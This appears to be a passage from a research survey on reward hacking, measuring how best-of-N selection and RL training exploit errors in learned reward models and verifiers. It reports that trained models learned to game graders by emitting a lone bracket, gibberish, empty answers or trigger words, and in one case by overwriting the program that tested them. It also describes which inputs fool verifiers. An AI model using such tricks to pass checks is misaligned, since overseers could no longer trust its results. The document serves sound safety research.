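Kwa and colleagues think that the error and the true reward are not independent in practice. In their tests, reward model scores appeared to be light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors should not cause reward hacking. Yet Gao and colleagues had measured a clear fall in true reward. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this fall, for example because optimisation activates features that raise the proxy score but that people dislike. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues might have had heavier tails than those they tested.

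The Gaussian result can reverse if the spread of the verifier's errors depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with an average of zero at every level of quality, but their standard deviation is 1 for a good answer (R = 1) and 2 for a bad answer (R = 0). To score 10, a good answer needs an error of nine standard deviations, while a bad answer needs only five. If good and bad answers are equally common, an answer that scores 10 is about 700 billion times more likely to be bad than good.

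In general, Gui and colleagues show, best-of-N ends at whichever level of true reward has the widest errors. The log-likelihood of an extreme score s contains the terms

$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2(r)} + \frac{s\,r}{\sigma^2(r)},$$

where σ(r) is the error's standard deviation at true reward r. The first term depends on r only through σ(r), and it grows with s², so at extreme scores it outweighs the second term, where the reward enters directly. If the worst answers have the widest errors, best-of-N ends at the worst answers, far below random choice.

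Gui and colleagues simulated this with a true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and errors about seven times as wide for the worst answers as for the best. They tested six overall correlations between score and true reward. In four of the six settings, the true reward of the answer chosen by best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased to 512. The largest fall was 1.94, more than half the reward's range, and left best-of-N worse than choosing an answer at random. In one of these four settings, the verifier still ranked pairs of answers correctly 82.8% of the time. When they gave the best answers the widest errors instead, the true reward was highest at N = 512 in all six settings.

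Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the verifier is exact except for true rewards between −1 and 1, where it adds mean-zero Gaussian noise. The expected true reward then no longer grows without limit as the score rises, although the errors are light-tailed and unbiased. They state that it returns to the average of 0, but a direct calculation gives a limit of 1. Nearly all extreme scores come from the noisy answers, but among these a better answer needs a smaller error to reach the same score, so the selected answers have true rewards close to 1. If the noise instead affected only true rewards between −2 and −1, the limit would be −1, well below average.

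Equalising the variance of the errors would not be enough to make a very high score informative, because the errors' tails could still differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is thickest for the worst answers. The expected true reward of the selected answers then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

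Dependence does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a true reward and an error that are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true reward of answers scoring above a high threshold m is then approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m.$$

The assumption that the true reward varies more than the error (a > b) guarantees a positive numerator, so the average keeps rising with m even if the verifier tends to overrate bad answers. Without that assumption, the average would fall only if a + c were negative. Score and true reward would then be negatively correlated overall, which an ordinary test would reveal at once. Jointly Gaussian errors are safer because their spread is the same at every level of true reward, so no group of bad answers can dominate the extreme scores through wider errors alone.

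Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a harmful example with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for worse answers. The true reward is never negative and averages 1 overall, but the average among answers above a threshold falls towards zero as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average is about 0.01 if the density of the errors falls as ε⁻³, and about 0.0001 if it falls as ε⁻⁵. However, the lighter tail also puts far fewer answers above that threshold. The average true reward of the top 1% is about 0.01 in both cases, so the heaviness of the tail makes no difference to a developer who selects a fixed share of answers.

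### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one, so there is no need to split the score into a reward and an error. Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random draws behaves, to find which of these two top scores is higher as N grows.

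Suppose the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are Gaussian with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a Gaussian is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). For small n the means matter most, but for large n the class with the larger standard deviation has the higher maximum, even if its mean is lower. The table shows which combination of means and standard deviations produces each of the four patterns described earlier, which Yano and colleagues call phases.

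| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises throughout, towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls throughout, towards zero |

If the spreads are equal, selection favors the class with the higher mean at every N. The second row is reward hacking, and a higher mean for correct answers only delays it. Yano and colleagues report that in most of the reward models they tested, correct answers had the higher mean and wrong answers often had the wider spread. These four patterns are the only ones possible for Gaussian scores, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities changes direction at most once as the score rises. Q therefore changes direction at most once, and by shape transfer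 so does accuracy.

Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

With a gap of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, n* is about 7 if σ_w = 1.5 and about 270,000 if σ_w = 1.2. The exponent in n* is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in spread, so a small mistake in estimating that difference can change n* by orders of magnitude.

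Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum, although the two agreed well in their simulations. Direct calculation for the same two cases, with half of all answers correct, shows that n* can also be far from the optimum. For σ_w = 1.5, accuracy peaks at about 65% at N = 5, close to n*, and drops below the 50% of a random draw before N = 100. For σ_w = 1.2, accuracy peaks at about 78% near N = 100, which is thousands of times smaller than n*, and falls to about 62% by N = 270,000. A rule that stops sampling at n* can therefore stop far too late.

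Even when best-of-N selection almost always picks a correct answer at large enough N, its failure rate falls slowly. With a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the N draws include one, the failure rate would shrink exponentially with N. With Gaussian scores and a wider spread for correct answers, it shrinks roughly as a power of N. A developer who extrapolates from how often at least one draw is correct will therefore overestimate how much best-of-N improves accuracy.

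### Scores between 0 and 1

Many verifiers output a probability, which cannot be heavy-tailed because it never exceeds 1. If every answer is either right or wrong, the verifier's error also cannot be independent of the true reward, unless the verifier never errs. Independence would require the error to have the same distribution for right and wrong answers, but it is zero or negative for right answers, whose true reward is 1, and zero or positive for wrong answers, whose true reward is 0.

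Gui and colleagues give a formula for right-or-wrong answers that needs no assumption about errors. Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the densities of the score among correct and wrong answers, and let Λ(s) = p₁(s)/p₀(s) be their ratio. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{Q(u)}{1-Q(u)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}\,\Lambda(s),$$

where s is the score at quantile u. If Λ grows without limit at the top of the range, best-of-N approaches perfect accuracy. If Λ approaches 1, best-of-N returns to the starting average, and if it approaches 0, nearly every selected answer is wrong. The earlier results are special cases. With independent errors, Λ is the ratio p_ε(s − 1)/p_ε(s), and with two Gaussian classes the wider one determines whether Λ ends at zero or infinity.

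Converting probabilities to logits, or applying any other strictly increasing function, rescales both densities by the same factor at each score, so Λ doesn't change. This matches the earlier finding that best-of-N depends only on ranks. Squeezing heavy-tailed scores into the range from 0 to 1 this way therefore doesn't make selection safer. Heavy-tailed scores can be harmless if the heavy tail comes from the correct answers.

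Best-of-N selection can fail completely even when the verifier's scores are bounded. In an invented example, a verifier spreads the scores of wrong answers evenly between 0 and 1, and scores correct answers with density 72s⁷(1 − s). Correct answers average 0.8, and the verifier ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in 80% of pairs. But it rarely gives a correct answer a score very close to 1. If half of all answers are correct, an answer scored 0.9 is correct 77% of the time, one scored 0.99 is correct 40% of the time, and one scored 0.999 is correct only 7% of the time. The accuracy of best-of-N therefore goes to zero as N grows. This happens because, on the logit scale, wrong answers have a heavier upper tail than correct ones, but both tails are light and exponential, so a test for heavy tails would not detect the problem.

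KL-penalised training does depend on whether the score is a probability or a logit. A probability can add at most 1 to the average score, so the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart cannot work on it. The logit has no upper limit, but it is heavy-tailed only if the share of answers with a probability within δ of 1 shrinks more slowly than any power of δ. In the invented example, an exact optimiser with β = 1 and the probability as its score produces correct answers 57% of the time, slightly more often than the starting model. With the logit as its score, the share of correct answers falls to zero as β decreases towards 1. Using the probability only delays the failure, because a small enough β concentrates the model on scores near 1, where almost every answer is wrong.

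## What tests with a frozen model found

Whether extra optimisation does harm depends on the errors at the top of a verifier's score range, so researchers have to measure those errors in real verifiers. The method that takes the least compute is to freeze the answering model, record many answers to each prompt, check which are correct, and run the verifier on all of them. Researchers can then use this pool to calculate the expected true reward of best-of-N for every N up to the pool's size. In a variant, they construct inputs that deserve a low score and check whether any get a high one.

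### Thirty-two answers per prompt

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models, with up to 340 billion parameters, on a set of recorded answers that Frick and colleagues released in 2024. The set covers five tasks: competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Each task has about 500 prompts with 32 answers each, written by four models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini.

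The tail excess is the average correctness of the four top-scoring answers out of 32, minus the average correctness of all 32. It was negative in only six of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, all of them on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Correctness lost between best N and N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
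| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Of the 65 pairs, only the one with Eurus-RM-7B has a statistically supported peak at more than one draw. Its correctness rises from one draw to two and then falls (95% interval for the fall: 1.8 to 10.0 points). The Skywork model's curve has the same shape, but its fall could be due to chance.

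For the other four models, the best N is 1, so even one extra sample lowers accuracy. The evidence is firm for Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, and weaker for InternLM2-1.8B. A second sample lowers accuracy when a model ranks a correct program above a wrong one in fewer than half of pairs, and all four do. Their errors extend well below their highest scores, and an ordinary pairwise test on MBPP+ would reveal them. Even Eurus ranks pairs only slightly better than chance. None of the six models is therefore an example of the most worrying case, a verifier that ranks answers well overall but fails at its highest scores. Low pairwise accuracy also predicted losses from further sampling about as well as tail excess did.

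The finding that failures are limited to code depends slightly on the width of the band. One GPQA pair also turns negative if the band contains only the top two answers, and Eurus moves to just above zero if it contains the top eight. To check the method, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately shallow scoring rule based on verbosity. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the method can detect failures outside code.

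The results also depend on which model wrote the programs. Eurus has a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. Between its best N and N = 32, it loses 1.1 points on the Llama programs and 17.8 on the Claude ones. The other five reward models also have a positive tail excess for some answering models and a negative one for others. A developer who switches answering models therefore can't rely on a test of the verifier with the old one.

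Wrong programs with scores at the top of the range look more polished than other wrong programs. They are about 13% longer, and they more often parse as valid Python, define the requested function and include documentation. But they are about 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or assertions. These are correlations in a shared pool of answers, so they don't prove that polish caused the high scores.

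With 32 answers per prompt, the test can detect only fairly common defects, so the 59 pairs without a negative tail excess have passed only a test of moderate selection.

### Changing the question but not the answers

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K. Four newer reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from Tulu 3, scored each answer both with and without the question.

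With the question present, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported fall up to N = 256. With the answer alone, only the curve for Tulu's accuracy on MATH-500 did, peaking at N = 4 and then falling by 6.0 points.

The missing question is the obvious explanation, since a reward model may need it to judge the answer, but the answer-only format also changed the answer's role. Chat models mark each message as coming from the user or the assistant, and this format presented the answer as a user's message. To separate the two changes, Gui and colleagues kept the usual roles and either replaced the question with a fixed placeholder or paired each answer with the wrong question.

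| Reward model | Input | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess, top 1% (points) | Best N | Fall by N = 256 (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu 3 8B | Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu 3 8B | Placeholder question | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu 3 8B | Wrong question | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
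| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Question and answer | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Placeholder question | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Wrong question | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

The placeholder gives Tulu no more information about the question than the answer-only format does, yet the failure disappears. The missing question therefore can't explain the failure by itself, and the change of role probably contributes. Tulu's answer-only scores on GSM8K also showed no supported fall. The experiment shows that the input format can create a bad top band for a reward model that otherwise passes the test on the same answers. A developer should test a verifier in the exact format that selection or training will use.

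The Skywork model still ranked 79% of pairs correctly without seeing the question, so it must get much of its signal from the answer text alone. Giving it a wrong question hurt its performance more than giving it none, and left the model's top 1% barely better than average.

The top answers in Tulu's answer-only ranking were shorter than the rest, with fewer equations and fewer clearly marked final answers. On MBPP+, the top-ranked wrong programs were longer than other wrong programs, so a simple correction for length would not fix both failures.

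### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues used a pool with many more answers per problem, which Brown and colleagues had released in 2024. It has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model that answered it. The problems come from MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F (formal mathematical proofs) and CodeContests (competitive programming). Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of a 2025 benchmark, RewardBench 2.

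In the reported scores for three combinations of task and answering model, correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 comparisons, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For example, on GSM8K answers from Llama 3 8B, the Skywork Qwen3-8B reward model gave correct answers an average score of 6.4 with a variance of 2.2. Wrong answers averaged 2.5 with a variance of 7.5.

They also compared the two groups problem by problem. As described earlier, if scores were Gaussian, the means and spreads would determine how accuracy changes as N grows. The table gives the share of cases with each combination. The shares in the first and last rows were calculated by subtraction from their figures.

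| Higher mean score | Wider spread | Pattern if scores are Gaussian | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises throughout | 18.1% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 70.8% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1.4% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls throughout | 9.7% |

Yano and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be evidence that reward hacking is common in practice. But 70.8% is the share of cases that meet a condition for an eventual fall, and it doesn't show at what N the fall begins. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly n*, which the formula puts at about 120 for the GSM8K example above. The same reward model's scores for MATH answers from Pythia-12B, a much weaker answering model, also meet the condition. But the two variances in that case, 19 and 20, are so close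 that n* exceeds 10⁸⁰ and the fall would never matter.

A large variance among wrong answers can also come from very low scores, which are harmless because best-of-N never selects them. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail at the low end for all six reward models. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful, since for the MATH answers from Pythia-12B, the Skywork Qwen3-8B scores of wrong answers passed a normality test on only about 9% of problems.

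The measured accuracy of best-of-N is more direct evidence. Yano and colleagues report it for four of the reward models, averaged over all problems and, separately, over those where they say reward hacking occurs.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Hacking subset, N = 32 | Hacking subset, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
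| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Averaged over all problems, accuracy was higher at N = 8,192 than at N = 32 for all four reward models. It fell steeply on the hacking subset, but if those problems were chosen because their accuracy fell, the selection partly explains the fall. Chance also matters more when N is close to the size of the pool. A sample of 8,192 from 10,000 answers usually includes the top-scoring one, so accuracy on a problem depends largely on whether that one answer is correct. Accuracy will fall on some problems just because their top-scoring answer happens to be wrong.

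### Why the two studies give different impressions

The gap between one supported peak in 65 pairs and 70.8% of cases comes mostly from what the studies count. Gui and colleagues count measured falls in accuracy that are too large to be chance. The 70.8% is the share of cases whose score distributions would produce a fall at some N if they were Gaussian.

Another difference is that Gui and colleagues average over about 500 prompts before they look for a fall, whereas Yano and colleagues classify each problem separately. If moving from N = 32 to a larger N lowers accuracy by 5 points on 70% of problems and raises it by 20 points on the other 30%, the average rises by 2.5 points even though accuracy falls on most problems. The average is the right figure for a developer who must choose one N for all prompts, but the curves for individual problems matter to one who can choose N for each prompt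 or who needs reliable answers to a particular kind of question.

Pool size affects the comparison in the same direction, since a fall that starts at N = 500 can show up in a pool of 10,000 but not in a pool of 32. Differences in models and tasks make the comparison harder still. The reward models in the 65 pairs are from 2024 or earlier, and their failures are all on short Python programs. Yano and colleagues tested newer reward models mostly on maths problems, and their overall averages do not separate code from maths. The two studies therefore can't show whether newer reward models have fixed the weakness on code.

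The studies broadly agree where they measure the same kind of quantity. Within the range tested, average accuracy usually rises or levels off with more samples, and failures occur mainly in particular tasks, problems and answering models.

### An early search for extreme scores

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of real reward models are heavy-tailed, as catastrophic Goodhart requires. They used two open reward models, Starling-RM-7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. One test used 30,000 sequences of random tokens. In another, Starling scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B.

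The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but an estimate based on the largest scores was also consistent with a light one.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used the reward model's gradients to search automatically for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence scored about 2.2, only moderately above the average for the Llama texts, and was extremely improbable under the Llama model, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise answered as before would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, the same as best-of-N with N of about 1.7 million, but the average score would rise by less than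 0.03.

The search therefore found no easy way to a very high score, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a stronger search might have succeeded. As explained earlier, light-tailed scores don't make selection safe either. Starling-RM-7B is one of the six reward models that later failed on MBPP+, where using it to choose among 32 programs lowered correctness by 16.5 points. That test used programs, whereas Kwa and colleagues used general text and random tokens.

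### Inputs with no valid answer

Other researchers have tested verifiers on inputs that contain no solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave model judges responses containing only punctuation or a stock opening phrase. Many judges, including leading commercial models, accepted some of these responses as correct, even though the judges had the reference answer. Huang and colleagues (2025) also tested maths verifiers on constructed patterns, in a study that includes training runs.

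Gui and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Bamba and colleagues for process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. The benchmark changes reasoning steps, but only some of the changes alter a step's meaning. The models could still give a high reward to fluent steps with corrupted content.

These tests prove that confident false positives exist, and can find some that a pool of ordinary answers would miss. They don't measure how often the answering model would produce such inputs. A judge that always accepts empty responses does no harm under best-of-N if the answering model never gives one. The acceptance rate for constructed inputs therefore can't be compared with the false positive rate for ordinary answers.

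### Why confidence can be high far from the training data

Even a well-trained verifier can become more certain about inputs unlike any it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for ReLU networks, a common class of neural networks, in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data*. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with a function that replaces negative values with zero. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input.

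Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The scaled input moves away from the origin in a straight line and eventually stays within one region for good. For a classifier with a single logit z, the output from then on is

$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + b,$$

where v and b are the slope and intercept for that region. If v · x is positive, the logit grows without limit and the probability σ(z) approaches 1. With v · x = 0.7 and b = 0, for example, the probability would be 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.999 at α = 10, although the input at α = 10 is further from anything in the training data. If v · x is negative, the probability approaches 0 instead. The network becomes uncertain far away only in the exceptional case where v · x is exactly zero.

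The theorem does not apply directly to verifiers built on language models, because text cannot be scaled up the way numbers can, and these models usually rescale their internal values at every layer, which stops the score from growing without limit. Its more general lesson still holds, because training fits the score only to the examples it uses, and a high probability on other inputs may just extend a trend that no longer applies. A verifier may also reject strange inputs as confidently as it accepts others, but an optimiser keeps only the inputs that the verifier accepts.

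### Answers the frozen model almost never gives

In *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to validate a verifier. Researchers can compare its scores with a fixed reference, measure the performance of a model trained on it, or search for inputs that it scores wrongly. Tests on recorded pools of answers are of the first kind, and tests on constructed inputs are of the third. Neither replaces measuring the performance of a trained model, because training changes which answers the verifier has to score.

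To see how large the change can be, suppose the frozen model gives a certain kind of wrong answer once in a million tries, so a pool of 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of containing one. Suppose also that the verifier scores this kind of answer 1.4 points above all others, which have equal scores. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the wrong answer's probability relative to the others by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The optimally trained model would then give the wrong answer more than half the time, even though a test on the recorded pool would almost certainly have missed it.

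A real training run may also miss the error, since the high score has no effect if the model never samples the wrong answer. But each update changes what the model samples next, so training can reach that answer through intermediate ones that each score slightly higher than the last. A pool recorded before training can't show whether such a path exists.

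## What training against learned verifiers found

Reinforcement learning makes answers the verifier accepts more likely, whether or not they are correct, so a false positive too rare to appear in a pool of recorded answers can become common during training.

### How a rare false positive spreads

Most of the training runs below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and the verifier scores them. Each answer's advantage is the distance of its score rᵢ from the group's average μ, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

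$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the verifier can only accept or reject, and it accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. If it accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.58. A false positive is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard prompts, where few other answers pass. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is one way training can plateau.

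Most of the experiments below use an accept-or-reject reward, which gives every accepted answer the same top score. They can show that training exploits false positives, but not that a verifier's most confident scores are less reliable than its moderately confident ones, because the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

Moya and colleagues worked out when false positives take over under such a reward. As before, p is the share of answers the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers, which are the directions in which the model's weights must move to make each group more likely. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, and the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

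$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term in the bracket is never negative. With the gradients fixed, it grows with q, because more of the training signal comes from wrong answers when they make up more of the accepted ones. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. This might happen, for example, if the model learns to end with a clearly marked result and the verifier scores clearly formatted answers too highly.

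If the model had a separate weight for each of the three groups, the bracketed term would reduce to 2q − 1. Wrong answers would then gain on correct ones only if they already made up more than half of accepted answers. This case is too optimistic, because it lets training raise the probability of correct answers directly. A real model can easily learn to output a single bracket or a stock phrase, but it may lack the skill to solve a hard problem.

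In simulations with small models, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong when training began. Correctness improved when this share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%. They also trained the language model Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

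Moya and colleagues taught the model this shortcut before the GRPO rounds, by fine-tuning it on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the checker accepted. The experiment shows how completely a model can come to rely on an available shortcut, but not how easily it would find one by itself. The checker was also a fixed rule, not a learned verifier.

A model's wrong answers also change as it improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% of those from the strongest. The study compared fixed models of different strengths, so it only suggests that a verifier's errors become more common during training.

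### Which errors training can exploit

For training to exploit an error, the model must be able to reach it, and it must pay more than a genuine attempt at the task. A simple calculation shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose the model takes a shortcut with probability P and otherwise makes a genuine attempt. The verifier accepts the shortcut with probability a_S and genuine attempts with probability a_G. If the model has one weight for each strategy and training follows the exact gradient, then

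$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{P}{1-P} = 2P(1-P)\,(a_S - a_G).$$

The shortcut spreads only if the verifier accepts it more often than genuine attempts. The factor P makes a rare shortcut spread slowly, so one that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as long to become dominant. Meanwhile, the model may get better at the task, which raises a_G and narrows the gap between the two acceptance rates.

Purely random errors cannot meet these conditions, because no behaviour triggers them. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with all rewards correct. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed.

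Systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, so a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 for up to 500 steps. At this difficulty, both models began at about 20% correct and could reach about 90% with the perfect checker.

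| Planted error | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger and 0.6% with the "python" trigger. The two triggers had different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. With "Certainly", a model opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

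To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated from the true reward:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where S_t is the set of answers containing trigger t and A* is the advantage under the perfect checker. A negative value means that answers with the trigger are worse than average. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers.

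| Trigger at the start | Conditional advantage | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Negative | Collapse |
| Common | Positive | Plateau |
| Rarer | Positive | The trigger spreads, then a plateau |
| Rarer | Negative | The trigger fades and does little harm |

The simple formula does not explain the last row, because under it a phrase that always passes can only spread. In a real model, learning to answer correctly also changes the wording of answers, which can eliminate a phrase that appears mostly in wrong ones. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of the starting model's answers, so even the rarest was far more common than the one-in-a-million errors that a recorded pool would miss.

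Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that fired only half the time, and they attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. The changing success rate of genuine attempts may also matter. A shortcut that replaces the calculation and passes half the time earns more reward than genuine attempts when the model's accuracy is 20%, but less when it is 90%, so the shortcut would have to spread early in training.

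The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted errors by accepting wrong answers on only one side of the right one, yet the models, especially OLMo, ended up worse than with the full range. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to overestimate or underestimate systematically.

Replacing the learned verifier with the perfect checker once every ten steps mostly turned plateaus into delays, but only slowed the collapse. Doing so every second step prevented it. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

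Models can also find triggers that nobody planted. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a model against an accept-or-reject judge, using ten random seeds on each of two maths datasets. According to Gupta and Joshi, five of the ten runs on MATH, the harder dataset, collapsed. Most of these settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. The other five used the same judge and data without collapsing, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe. If half of all runs collapse, three in a row will still succeed one time in eight.

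A model in training takes much longer to find some verifier errors than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers built eight biases into the judges that graded a model's answers. The model learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit biases less closely tied to the task. It never exploited the other two.

Earlier fine-tuning can make a shortcut easier for a model to find during reinforcement learning. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, models could pass by overwriting the program that tested them. Researchers first fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which used this trick. Two of the six began using it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models without this fine-tuning also learned the trick, but their true reward plateaued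 rather than collapsing.

### Accuracy and resistance in maths verifiers

A more accurate verifier is not always harder to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found this in *From Accuracy to Robustness* while trying to fix a weakness of rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with the reference answer. These checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because of differences in format. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

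They trained Qwen2.5-7B against several versions of this combined checker. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training questions and estimated the true reward by having GPT-4o grade the model's answers. In a separate test on 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders.

The first version used a small general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the verifier. The trained model's best average score on six maths benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the verifier to grade answers, which made it more accurate on recorded answers. But after about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier surged while the reward from GPT-4o fell steeply. The trained model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint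 in this run averaged 55.6%.

They also created 13 kinds of nonsense or misleading answers to 471 problems and recorded how often each verifier accepted them. The table includes a third verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers the verifier accepted. Both cover only answers that the rules had rejected.

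| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts misleading openings | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
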